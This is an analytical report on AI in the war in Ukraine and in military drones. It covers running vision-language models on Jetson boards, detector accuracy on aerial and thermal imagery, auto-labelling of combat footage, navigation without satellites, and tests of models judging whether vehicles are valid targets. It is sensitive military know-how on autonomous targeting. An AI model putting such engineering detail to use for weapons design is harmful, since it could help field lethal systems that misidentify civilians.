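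By late 2026 there were signs of change. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reported a combat mission of nearly 20 km. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) attributes the claim of a world first to the robots' maker, Tencore. In an earlier interview, Tencore had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first. If both reports describe the same mission, the robots covered nearly 20 km in 17 hours, or little more than 1 km/h including stops. That may be fast enough for delivering water and ammunition. The evidence is still the manufacturer's account of a few runs, compared with a total of a thousand a day.

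### Delta, and where language comes in

Much of the AI that helps these vehicles runs elsewhere. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and connects them through software called Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Delta now also has live video, secure messaging, and tools to tell friend from foe and keep drones out of one another's way. It collects reports from drones, satellites, listening stations, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot, and shows the result on commanders' phones or tablets.

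Delta's video system, Vezha, uses the Avengers team's models to rank streams so that analysts first look at those showing fighting or moving vehicles. It also searches poor-quality or high-altitude footage for small objects that people miss. As of early 2025, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. Delta gives drone crews a better idea of where to look, and people decide which drone to send.

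This network also uses language processing. A Ukrainian system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, reads soldiers' group chats and extracts names, places and equipment. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts human labour by an estimated 99 per cent. Griselda sends its findings to Delta, and a drone operator near the reported location can then fly over to check them.

CSIS's 2025 case studies don't describe any of their drones or modules as running a language model or a VLM. Where CSIS identifies the on-board method, it is a detector, a tracker or a navigation algorithm. That evidence is nearly two years old and doesn't show what the V2U's successors or Tencore's robots use now. Makers and armies say all of these systems use "AI", a term that covers both a tracker that fits on a $50 module and a model with billions of parameters. Confirming that any vehicle in this war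 has carried a language model or a VLM in combat would require someone to recover the software or the developer to describe it in enough detail to check. Small vision models and remote pilots are enough to explain the attacks and missions recounted here.

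## How large a model can a small drone carry?

A small drone can carry a vision-language model of a few billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. Such a model fits in the memory of a computer light enough to fly, but it can take from a fraction of a second to ten seconds to answer. This delay, more than memory, determines which of the five functions the model could perform.

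Most of the measurements come from Jetsons, small computers that Nvidia makes for robots. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) notes that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Jetsons, and that Russia buys them on the grey market.

### Fitting the model into memory

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer normally has to hold all of them in memory to run the model. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits each, 4 billion parameters need 8 GB, which is the entire memory of a Jetson Orin Nano. Engineers therefore round the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits each, 4 billion parameters need about 2 GB and 12 billion need about 6 GB.

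Besides the model itself, the computer needs memory for the picture, the question, the intermediate results and the rest of the drone's software. A 12-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB board leaves about 2 GB for all of these.

Rounding often loses little information. In *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed the language part of five small VLMs to 4 bits and ran the models on two larger Jetsons. On a general test of image understanding, four of the models scored within about 4 per cent of their uncompressed versions. Some scored slightly higher, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. The fifth, whose language part has only half a billion parameters, lost 11 to 16 per cent. Compression also made the models write answers more slowly, because the processor had to convert the 4-bit numbers back to a larger format before calculating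 with them.

Shin and colleagues left out the 8 GB Orin Nano because it kept running out of memory during the conversion to 4 bits, which briefly needs much more memory than the finished model. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by loading files that were already compressed, and ran a 2-billion-parameter VLM on the same kind of board.

### How far a drone flies while a model answers

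A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so the rate at which memory delivers data limits how fast the model can write. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives that rate as 270 GB a second for the Jetson Thor, a newer and much larger board, and 8,000 GB a second for a data-centre chip. A 6 GB model can therefore write at most 45 tokens a second on the Thor and about 1,300 on the data-centre chip.

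A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 1 metre while a detector spends 50 milliseconds processing a frame. That time is realistic. *Energy-Efficient Fast Object Detection on Edge Devices for IoT Systems* (2026) reports 45 to 77 milliseconds on a Jetson, and *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) lists a lightweight detector at 23 milliseconds on the Orin Nano.

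VLMs are slower. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter VLM on a laptop standing in for a drone's computer. The model took 5.7 seconds per image, and the drone would fly 114 metres in that time. Two studies from late 2026 used real embedded boards. Liao and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model on the Orin Nano and on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) with an added AI chip. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, mainly on the Thor.

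| VLM and computer | Output | Time | Travel at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, Jetson AGX Thor (Duan and colleagues) | One word | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 2 billion, Jetson Orin Nano (Liao and colleagues) | One token | about 0.8 s | 16 m |
| 4 billion, Jetson AGX Thor (Duan and colleagues) | None yet, image processing only | 1.5 s | 31 m |
| 2 billion, Jetson Orin Nano (Liao and colleagues) | About 120 tokens | 5.6 s | 112 m |
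| 4 billion, laptop (Barkley and colleagues) | Full answer | 5.7 s | 114 m |
| 2 billion, Raspberry Pi with AI chip (Liao and colleagues) | About 120 tokens | 9.7 s | 194 m |

On the Orin Nano, most of the delay comes from generating the answer, so a drone that needs only a "yes" or "no" could get one in under a second. Short answers may be less accurate, though. When Liao and colleagues cut the model off after 32 tokens, it got 32 per cent of 25 test questions right, compared with 64 per cent at 256 tokens. Part of that drop came from cutting long answers off partway instead of asking the model for short ones.

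Parameter count is a poor guide to how quickly a model encodes an image. Duan and colleagues found that the image encoder was 16 times faster in some designs than in others. One 4-billion-parameter model used more energy on a single image than an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

The model can take seconds to divide up a search area or to read an order, which it can do before launch. It can also check a parked vehicle if the drone notices it early enough. The Ukrainian recognition software that CSIS described works at about 1 km, which is 50 seconds of flight and enough for eight answers of 5.7 seconds each. Over the last 300 metres there is time for only two. Waiting until the drone is closer gives the model a better picture but less time, unless the drone can circle or hover.

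Models this slow can't steer a drone, as the quadrotor's update rates suggested. A lorry doing 64 km/h moves about 100 metres in 5.7 seconds. But a small detector and tracker can keep the drone on course while a VLM examines one frame in the background, provided the board can run all of them together. Steckler's claim that reasoning models take far longer to decide than the battlefield would permit is right for steering and fast-moving targets, but too broad for orders and parked vehicles. It is also wrong for slow machines, since a ground robot moving at 1 km/h covers only 1.6 metres in 5.7 seconds.

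### Power, heat and price

The Orin Nano drew 13.5 watts while running its VLM, and the Raspberry Pi with its AI chip drew 6.6 watts. The Thor drew between 53 and 66 watts when giving one-word answers. On a drone with a 50 watt-hour battery, running the VLM throughout a 20-minute flight would use 9 per cent of the battery with the Orin Nano and 40 per cent with the Thor at 60 watts. A bigger battery and better cooling would add weight, which reduces the drone's range or payload. The Thor is therefore a poor fit for a small drone, while the Orin Nano's power consumption is tolerable.

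Other software also needs a share of the power. In *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026), an Orin Nano that was only working out its own position from camera images averaged 6.3 watts, against 4.7 when idle. A VLM uses especially large amounts of energy when it watches continuously. Duan and colleagues calculate that if a model processes ten frames for every ten-token answer, image processing takes 92 to 97 per cent of the energy. A drone would use less energy if a low-power detector picked out occasional frames for the VLM.

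Heat is a problem mainly for computers without a suitable chip. The Raspberry Pi, running the VLM on its ordinary processor, reached about 85°C and had to slow down after about 15 minutes, which cut its output by about a quarter. With the AI chip it stayed near 55°C, and the Orin Nano stayed at or below 65°C. The tests took place indoors at about 20°C with fans running, so the computers were easier to cool than they would be in a sealed case in July.

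Price is a tighter limit on drones that armies expect to lose. If the $500 drone with a $100 guidance module from the earlier example succeeds three times in four, each success costs $800. A drone that never missed could therefore cost up to $800 without raising the cost per success, which leaves $300 for its computer. That is about what The Fourth Law charges for its guidance module, according to Steckler, although CSIS reported a lower price in 2025. A VLM that needs a more expensive computer would have to justify its price some other way, perhaps by replacing crew members or avoiding attacks on wrecks. On a long-range drone costing many times more, the same computer would hardly affect the price.

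### What the "30 per cent worse" figure measures

Steckler writes that the best object detectors available for on-board computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The paper gives no calculation, but it links to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review of a popular family of detectors. The numbers in that review suggest that the figure doesn't mean a detector loses 30 per cent of its accuracy when somebody moves it from a laboratory to a drone.

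The review compares small and large models by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and draws tight boxes around them. The test pictures are everyday photographs. The smallest version of the YOLO26 detector scores 39.8, which is 30 per cent lower than the best detector listed (56.5) and 25 per cent lower than the large version of YOLO26 (about 53). A later version of the review adds YOLO27, whose smallest and largest models score 42.3 and 60.4, also a gap of 30 per cent.

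A drone can also carry a larger model than the smallest, however. The next size up of YOLO27 scores 49.6, only 18 per cent below the largest. Even the largest has just 72 million parameters, or about 0.15 GB at 16 bits, so it would easily fit in an Orin Nano's memory. The obstacle is speed, since the largest takes nearly four times as long per picture as the smallest on a powerful graphics card. *Albireo* (2026) tested the extra-large version of YOLO26 on two embedded boards, the AGX Orin and the Thor.

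The 30 per cent is therefore roughly what a designer gives up by choosing the smallest, fastest detector, and it doesn't mean that a drone misses 30 per cent more tanks. The loss can be much larger on cheaper hardware. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* reports that on microcontrollers, the simplest and cheapest processors, the fastest detectors score 7 to 17 on a different test. The most accurate score 35 to 41 but take 1.3 to nearly 13 seconds per picture.

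### Can a model in a data centre power an autonomous weapon?

The largest models run in the cloud, in data centres that users reach over a network. Horowitz told Schneider that a model available only through the cloud "almost by definition" can't power an autonomous weapon, because effective autonomous weapons generally won't have a data link.

The practical half of this argument is strong, because a jammer that cuts off the pilot also cuts off the data centre. A satellite company can also cut the connection by changing its terms, as Ukrainian interceptor crews found with Starshield. A weapon that relies on a distant model would stop working just when autonomy was supposed to help.

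The "by definition" half is weaker, because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon applies wherever the computer is. A drone would be autonomous under the directive if it sent pictures over a fibre-optic cable or a satellite link to a model in a data centre, and the model picked a target and ordered the attack without anyone approving it. A person could use the link to intervene, but wouldn't have to.

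Horowitz limited the claim to "where the technology is right now", and it is already becoming less true as models shrink. Anyone can download the Qwen and Gemma models that Barkley and colleagues ran on a laptop, and use them without a network. The cloud argument therefore applies to companies that sell access only through their own data centres, not to language models in general. But the models a drone can carry are much weaker. The 2024 2-billion-parameter VLM that Liao and colleagues tested answered only 60 to 64 per cent of their questions correctly, even without a tight limit on length.

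Larger vehicles can carry better computers. *Albireo* lists the AGX Orin with 32 GB of memory and a 60-watt rating, and the Thor with 128 GB and 130 watts. A boat, an armoured vehicle or a large aircraft could supply that much power. At 4 bits per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model needs 100 GB and would fit on the Thor. But it would generate at most 2.7 tokens a second, so a 120-token answer would take at least 44 seconds. That might be fast enough for replanning a patrol at sea, but hardly for choosing a moving target. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token would be faster.

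The hardware is also improving. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that the same robot-control model took 310 milliseconds per call on a Jetson Orin and 127 on a Thor. At 20 metres a second, a drone would fly about 6 metres during each call on the Orin and 2.5 on the Thor.

A model could also run on a computer near the front, instead of on the drone or in a distant data centre. Steckler describes Ukraine's computing as a mix of Western cloud services, domestic data centres and smaller computers near the front, and says it is already under strain. A computer in a dugout could run a far larger model than a drone can, and a short cable link to it would be hard to jam. The computer could read orders and check pictures for several drones, but any drone beyond the reach of the link would have to rely on its own small model.

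### Would drones run by language models favour rich states?

Cheap drones have helped weaker armies against stronger ones. Carnegie AI Safety's blog post *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* predicts that language models will undo this, because a model directing a drone can only be as good as the data it receives, and the United States and China have by far the most satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply it. Maven, the American targeting system, had 179 live data feeds in 2024, according to the post. The argument doesn't depend on the price of chips, and the post concedes that small local models are cheap to run.

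This is most plausible for attacks deep in enemy territory, where a drone can't tell from its own camera which of a thousand buildings matters. It is less convincing near the front, where the drone can see what it needs to judge. In the post's scenario, American drones loiter in enemy airspace and receive fresh intelligence by optical link. They would then depend on a link again, which on-board models were supposed to avoid. Loading the data before launch avoids the problem, but the data goes out of date.

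A military can also own sensors without having usable data. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI programme, who said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape", and reports that the US Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships record. Ukraine, a much poorer country, built Delta, but this is only a partial counterexample because Delta relies partly on allied intelligence and on computing from Western companies.

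Even before anyone proposed putting language models on drones, rich states had better intelligence, and cheap drones still hurt them. The prediction requires language models to make that intelligence much more useful, and the post describes a scenario where this happens but gives no measurements. Money could matter more directly through the vehicles it buys. A poor army can afford a downloaded model on a small board, while a rich one can buy large drones and boats that carry a Thor or better, and can afford to lose some of them.

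## Do general-purpose vision models find and track objects better?

A small detector trained on enough labelled pictures usually finds objects about as well as a general-purpose vision model, or better, and runs many times faster. General-purpose models do better when nobody has had time to collect those pictures. They can also label footage to train a small detector before a drone takes off, and this may be their most useful contribution to perception.

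### How the two kinds of detector work

A closed-set detector, such as a YOLO model, draws boxes around objects in a picture and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for every class on a fixed list. Suppose a harbour's detector with three classes scores one box 0.88 for boat, 0.07 for buoy and 0.02 for swimmer. The software labels the box "boat", removes any overlapping duplicates, and keeps the box if 0.88 is above the threshold. The 0.88 can't be read as an 88 per cent chance that the label is right unless someone has compared the detector's scores with its actual results.

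An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed list with words that the user types. One part of the model turns the phrase into a list of numbers, and another does the same for regions of the picture. During training on captioned pictures, the model learns to give matching phrases and regions similar numbers. Grounding DINO, a widely used detector of this kind, also mixes text and image at several stages, so the words influence which regions it examines, as Tsourveloudis (2026) explains in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*

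One common way to compare the two lists is cosine similarity. Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Det*, use it in a detector built on Grounding DINO. For a region *a* and a phrase *b*, the score is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies their lengths, so that only their direction counts. Real models use hundreds of numbers, but suppose a region has just three: (4, 3, 0).

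| Phrase | Its numbers | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rowing boat" | (3, 4, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| "surfboard" | (4, 0, 3) | (16 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.64 |
| "buoy" | (0, 3, 4) | (0 + 9 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the detector reports a rowing boat. But if the user types only "surfboard" and lowers the threshold to 0.6, it labels the same boat a surfboard. A high score means a region resembles the phrase more than most things do, which is how Grounding DINO mislabeled excavators as tanks in tests by Barkley and colleagues.

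### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of objects missed, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose the harbour holds ten rowing boats. At a high threshold the detector draws eight boxes and six are right, so precision is 75 per cent and recall is 60 per cent. At a lower threshold it draws 20 boxes and nine are right, so recall rises to 90 per cent but precision falls to 45 per cent. Someone watching a screen might prefer the lower threshold, because dismissing a false alarm takes a second or two. If a weapon attacks without human approval, each false alarm could lead to an attack on the wrong object.

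Tsourveloudis's test shows how much a detector's precision can differ from the share of objects it finds. It ran five open-vocabulary detectors, none of them trained on aerial pictures, on 3,592 drone and satellite images containing 86,558 objects. OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, found 25 per cent of the objects, but only 31 per cent of its boxes were right. Grounding DINO, with "Aerial view of" added to each prompt, raised just 160 false alarms, for a precision of 93 per cent, but missed 98 per cent of the objects.

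The number of phrases in the prompt mattered more than their wording. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 class names at once, it found 218 objects. When it searched only for classes present in the picture, one at a time, it found 3,409. Many of the class names overlap ("vehicle", "small car", "passenger car"), which makes them hard to tell apart. The result is mildly good news for drone crews, who usually want to find one or two kinds of object and can keep the prompt short.

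A detector that is precise on pictures full of objects can perform badly in a search over empty fields, because most frames won't contain the object and nobody can tell the drone in advance which ones will. Suppose a detector examines three frames a second during a 20-minute flight and raises a false alarm in one frame in a hundred, or 36 in total. If the area contains one real target and the detector reports it once, precision is under 3 per cent.

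### Accuracy on aerial and thermal pictures

Researchers use average precision to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. This score out of 100, used earlier for YOLO models, averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall.

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 sets of pictures of things that are uncommon in web photographs. On the aerial sets, the general-purpose model Grounding DINO had a clear lead when there were very few training pictures. It scored 21.8 using only the class names and 31.8 after further training on ten examples of each class, while the best YOLO model scored 18.2 with the same examples.

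The lead disappears with full training data. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on all the labels in the same 100 sets. Grounding DINO scored 62.3. The largest version of RF-DETR, a closed-set detector designed for speed, scored 63.5 and took 16 milliseconds per picture, compared with 310 for Grounding DINO. Some of that twentyfold difference comes from software, because RF-DETR ran in an optimised format that Grounding DINO doesn't support. Grounding DINO needs only about two and a half times as much arithmetic.

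A newer general-purpose model, SAM 3, does better on drone photographs. It outlines whatever a text prompt names. In *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SAM 3 scored 26.1 on VisDrone, a standard set of drone photographs, without any training on them. A medium-sized YOLO trained on all of VisDrone's labels scored 20.3. This is the best evidence that a general-purpose model can beat the small detectors, but some of the lead probably comes from sharper images. SAM 3 worked on pictures 1,008 pixels wide and the YOLO on pictures 640 pixels wide, and objects in drone photographs are often tiny.

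| Pictures | General-purpose model, prompt only | The same model after further training | Closed-set detector after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone photographs, VisDrone (Yang and colleagues) | 26.1 | 27.1 (about 5% of labels) | 20.3 (all labels) |
| Floating waste (Yang and colleagues) | 18.8 | 41.1 (about 5% of labels) | 50.3 (all labels) |
| Aerial sets (Robicheaux and colleagues) | 21.8 | 31.8 (ten examples per class) | 18.2 (ten examples per class) |
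| 100 mixed sets (Robicheaux and colleagues; Robinson and colleagues) | 15.7 | 62.3 (all labels) | 63.5 (all labels) |

SAM 3 is also slow. On a Jetson AGX Orin it processed 2.9 pictures a second, while the YOLO model processed 188. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel about 7 metres in the time SAM 3 takes to process one picture. In Tsourveloudis's study, two open-vocabulary detectors built for speed processed more than 50 pictures a second, but each found at most 2 per cent of the objects.

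The view from above is part of the problem. General-purpose models learn mostly from photographs taken at ground level, where a car's wheels and doors are visible, but from directly overhead a car looks like a coloured rectangle. Many of Tsourveloudis's pictures are satellite images, so the results may understate how well the models would work on an FPV drone, which approaches low and films vehicles from the side. Further training closes much of the gap. In *OS-W2S* (2025), which describes a system for labelling aerial pictures automatically, Grounding DINO's score on a more lenient version of average precision rose from 7.7 to 57.3 after training on such pictures.

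Thermal cameras, which armies use at night, cause a similar drop. Their pictures show heat, with little texture and no colour. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that training Grounding DINO on human-labelled thermal pictures improved its score on six of seven thermal sets, in one case from 8.1 to 20.0 and in another from 52.2 to 70.6. So a soldier can type "person" and get useful results at night from a model that hasn't been trained on thermal pictures, but an army with labelled thermal footage should train the model on it.

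### Where a text prompt helps

A prompt saves the most time when an object is new, such as a lorry with a home-made metal frame over the cab, because the crew can search for it without waiting for engineers to retrain a detector. Tsourveloudis gives the civilian example of a disaster team looking for overturned vehicles or temporary shelters that aren't on any detector's class list.

The result may be poor, but nothing better is available on the first day. After that, even a few pictures help a great deal. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the Roboflow sets, again with ten examples per class, the winning team scored 50.1, against 33.3 for ordinary fine-tuning of Grounding DINO. This suggests starting with prompts, adding a handful of labelled examples within hours or days, and training a small detector once there is enough footage.

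However, Robinson and colleagues warn that further training on one set of images makes a model somewhat worse at finding other things. An open-vocabulary detector trained heavily on 20 kinds of vehicle starts to behave like a slow closed-set detector.

Large chat models also did poorly on the aerial sets in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.4 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL scored 4.6, both far below Grounding DINO. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that these models lost points because they don't give a confidence score for each box or prevent boxes from overlapping. Both models are now old, and their successors may well draw better boxes.

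### Large models as teachers

A model that is too slow to run on board can still label training images beforehand on a server. Yang and colleagues tested this by training SAM 3 further on about 5 per cent of a dataset's labelled images, having it label the rest, and then training a small YOLO model on both sets. Only the YOLO model would run on the vehicle, and its speed would be unchanged.

| Training of the medium YOLO | VisDrone | Average of six sets |
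|---|---|---|
| 5% of human labels | 12.5 | 45.7 |
| 5% of human labels, the rest by SAM 3 | 18.5 | 51.6 |
| All human labels | 20.3 | 57.3 |

On VisDrone, SAM 3's labels recovered about three-quarters of what the missing human labels would have added. On X-ray pictures, they lowered the YOLO's score from 73.0 to 69.8. The first step, training SAM 3 further, matters most. In a test on pictures of rubbish, SAM 3's labels gave a YOLO worse results than its own labels did when SAM 3 had no further training, but much better results when it had.

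Yang and colleagues also address the teacher's low-confidence labels. If engineers delete such a label, the object is still in the picture, and the small detector learns to treat it as background. Their method keeps the label but doesn't count it for or against the detector. The gain was tiny, but armies do face this problem when their opponents hide things.

Other groups have reached similar results. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and Sela (2025) used no human labels and still trained detectors that were competitive on several datasets, probably because general-purpose models already recognise common objects well. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharva and Patel (2025) consider vision-language models (VLMs) too slow to use directly in a car and too likely to report objects that aren't there.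 They instead train two YOLO models side by side on VLM-generated labels, using each model to help the other ignore suspicious labels. Small, distant objects remain difficult. *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that automatic outlines of faraway drones often have ragged or broken edges, and tries running SAM 3 again on an enlarged part of the image.

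Large models can also make the training pictures. For Thermal-Det, Ranasinghe and colleagues converted more than a million ordinary photographs into artificial thermal images. The objects stay in the same place, so the existing bounding boxes still fit, and software removed words such as "red" or "sunlit" from the captions. The detector was then trained on about 250,000 real pairs, in which a teacher model received the colour photograph and the student model received the thermal picture of the same scene. A language model wrote captions during training but is not part of the finished detector. On FLIR-Aligned, one of the thermal datasets, the detector scored 37.2, compared with 33.7 for Grounding DINO without further training and 41.4 for Grounding DINO trained on human labels. But elsewhere in the paper, Grounding DINO scores only 20.0 under the same dataset name, so differences of a few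 points may not be reliable.

A small detector can reuse part of a general-purpose model. RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a vision model trained on a huge collection of pictures (unrelated to Grounding DINO, despite the similar name). Using DINOv2 instead of an older starting point raised RF-DETR's score on everyday photographs by 2 points. By comparison, Robicheaux and colleagues found that making a YOLO bigger added at most 2.6 points across their 100 sets.

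### Do armies train detectors this way?

Ukraine has extensive combat footage for training AI. Its Avengers Labs platform holds millions of pictures from cameras and infrared sensors at the front, and in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies may train models on 5 million frames, but the data must stay inside the platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). More than 100 Ukrainian companies already train on combat data through another service, Brave1 Dataroom (УНН, *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*). *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users that gained more than 500,000 hours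 of drone video.

Labelling 5 million frames by hand would be very slow. Robicheaux and colleagues spent 1,693 hours checking, correcting and preparing 164,149 pictures that volunteers had already labelled, or about 37 seconds per picture. At that rate, the frames would take one person around 52,000 hours, or some 25 years of full-time work. SAM 3 on a single Jetson would label them in about 20 days. Nobody would label every frame from scratch, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, but there is still a clear incentive to use a large model.

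These figures don't show whether Ukraine does so. People, large models or a mixture of both could have drawn the boxes. A wrecked drone wouldn't show who drew them, because it would contain only the small detector. The clearest documented military interest is American. Thermal-Det has a co-author at the Army Research Laboratory, and an Army contract paid for the work. That research used public pictures and doesn't show that the Army has fielded a detector trained this way.

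The Ukrainian ministry says that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Strictly speaking, the 70 per cent figure can't be recall, the share of all targets that were found, because nobody has a complete list of the targets that both people and software missed. Antoniuk gives no figure for false alarms.

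If large models do label the footage, they shorten each round of retraining the perception system, but retraining still has to wait for the first footage of something new.

### Following an object from frame to frame

A simple tracker predicts where an object should be next from its recent movement, then matches it to a detected box that overlaps the prediction. This works best when objects move only a little between frames. A lorry travelling at 64 km/h moves 9 centimetres between frames at 188 frames a second. At SAM 3's 2.9 frames a second, it moves 6 metres, about its own length, and in a convoy the tracker could easily switch to the lorry behind.

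Speed therefore favours small models for tracking even more than for detection. A general-purpose model can still find "the lorry with the blue cover" once and pass its bounding box to a fast tracker. Tsourveloudis cites Follow Anything, a 2024 system that combines open-vocabulary detection with tracking. A large model might also recognise the lorry again after it has passed behind a wood, when its last known position is less useful. The accuracy scores above don't show how well that works, because they come from single pictures.

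### Finding the way without satellites

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its motion sensors and from how the ground moves past its camera, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, it is off by 100 metres after 10 kilometres. The Tomahawk missile and Ukraine's long-range drones correct this drift by matching the camera picture to stored images of the ground.

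Older matching methods compare patterns of light and dark, or distinctive points such as corners, both of which change when snow falls or the sun moves. Features from a general-purpose model such as DINOv2 capture more of what is in the picture, so a road junction in winter might still resemble the same junction in summer. This is a good reason to expect some improvement in matching, but the gains in detection don't measure it. The poor results on overhead and thermal pictures also suggest that such features can fail when the camera's pictures differ from those used in training.

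Steckler finds that visual navigation works best on high-flying aircraft, and that low FPV drones have no reference pictures of equivalent quality. A camera pointing straight down with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip of ground twice as wide as the drone is high. At 1,000 metres, the strip is 2 kilometres wide and probably includes roads, field boundaries and perhaps a river. At 20 metres, it is 40 metres wide and may contain only grass. A forward-facing camera shows the sides of trees and houses, while the satellite image shows their tops.

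Darkness removes most of the detail that an ordinary camera could match to a stored map. A thermal camera still produces a picture, but it shows warm roads and cold roofs, while the map is usually a daylight photograph. Shelling also destroys the buildings and tree lines used for matching, so a satellite image from last spring may show a village that no longer exists. A better model can handle some of these differences, but it can't match landmarks that are gone.

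According to Steckler, the best navigation systems combine several kinds of sensor, which adds weight and requires more computing and power. Large long-range drones can carry the extra equipment, but small, expendable FPV drones can't, so they still depend on their pilots to navigate.

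## Can a vision-language model tell whether an object is a valid target?

When the picture is clear, a small vision-language model can often tell a tank from a lorry and a wreck from a working vehicle. Judging whether the law allows an attack is harder, because the deciding facts may not be in the picture. Researchers have tested on images whether models can make the first two distinctions, but have published very little on whether they can make the legal judgment.

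### Type, state and legal status

Suppose a drone films an armoured vehicle at the edge of a village. Identifying it as a target takes three judgements. *Type* is what the vehicle is, such as a tank or a lighter vehicle that carries infantry. *State* is whether it still works or has been wrecked. *Legal status* is whether the law of war allows attacking it and the people in or near it.

A camera can record signs of an object's type and state, such as a long gun barrel or a missing turret, but often not its legal status. Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only military objectives. The United States has not ratified the protocol but treats the distinction as binding, according to *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025). A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded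 to fight becomes protected, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. A house becomes a military objective when soldiers turn it into a command post, but it may look no different from above.

A single frame of a man with a rifle beside a road could show a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding animals. Someone who had watched him for an hour, or who knew that civilians in the area carry weapons, would have a better chance of telling which.

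In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. The US military believed the jugs were explosives, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters near the Lebanese border, also after the family had handled water jugs. A camera can show somebody lifting containers into a car, but not what is inside them. Just Security suggests that software trained on older car-bomb footage may have picked out both cars, but concedes that outsiders can't know.

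Wounds are also hard to judge from the air. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps medics assess a casualty they can't yet reach. It combines drone video, which shows posture and behaviour, with sensors on the casualty's body that measure heart rate, breathing and movement, but an attacking drone has only the video and not the sensor data.

### The Carnegie Mellon tests

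In February 2026, Barkley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the most direct test of whether a model can recognise a vehicle's type and state. They recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6, filmed as if from an FPV drone. Fifteen showed vehicles that weren't tanks, such as army lorries and excavators, 20 showed destroyed armoured vehicles, and 20 showed working ones. The working ones were half tanks and half infantry fighting vehicles, which are lighter and carry troops.

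Grounding DINO searched each clip for a "military tank". Four VLMs then answered three questions about the frame with the highest detection score: whether the object was really a tank, as detected; whether the vehicle was working or destroyed; and whether it was a tank or an infantry fighting vehicle.

| Model | Non-tanks rejected (15 clips) | Wrecks recognised (20) | Working vehicles recognised (20) | Tank or infantry vehicle (20) |
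|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 80% | 15% | 55% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on every question. Both Gemma models strongly tended to answer "destroyed", which Gemma3-12B did for 32 of the 40 vehicles. Gemma3-4B got 47.5 per cent right on that question, less than it would have scored by answering "destroyed" every time.

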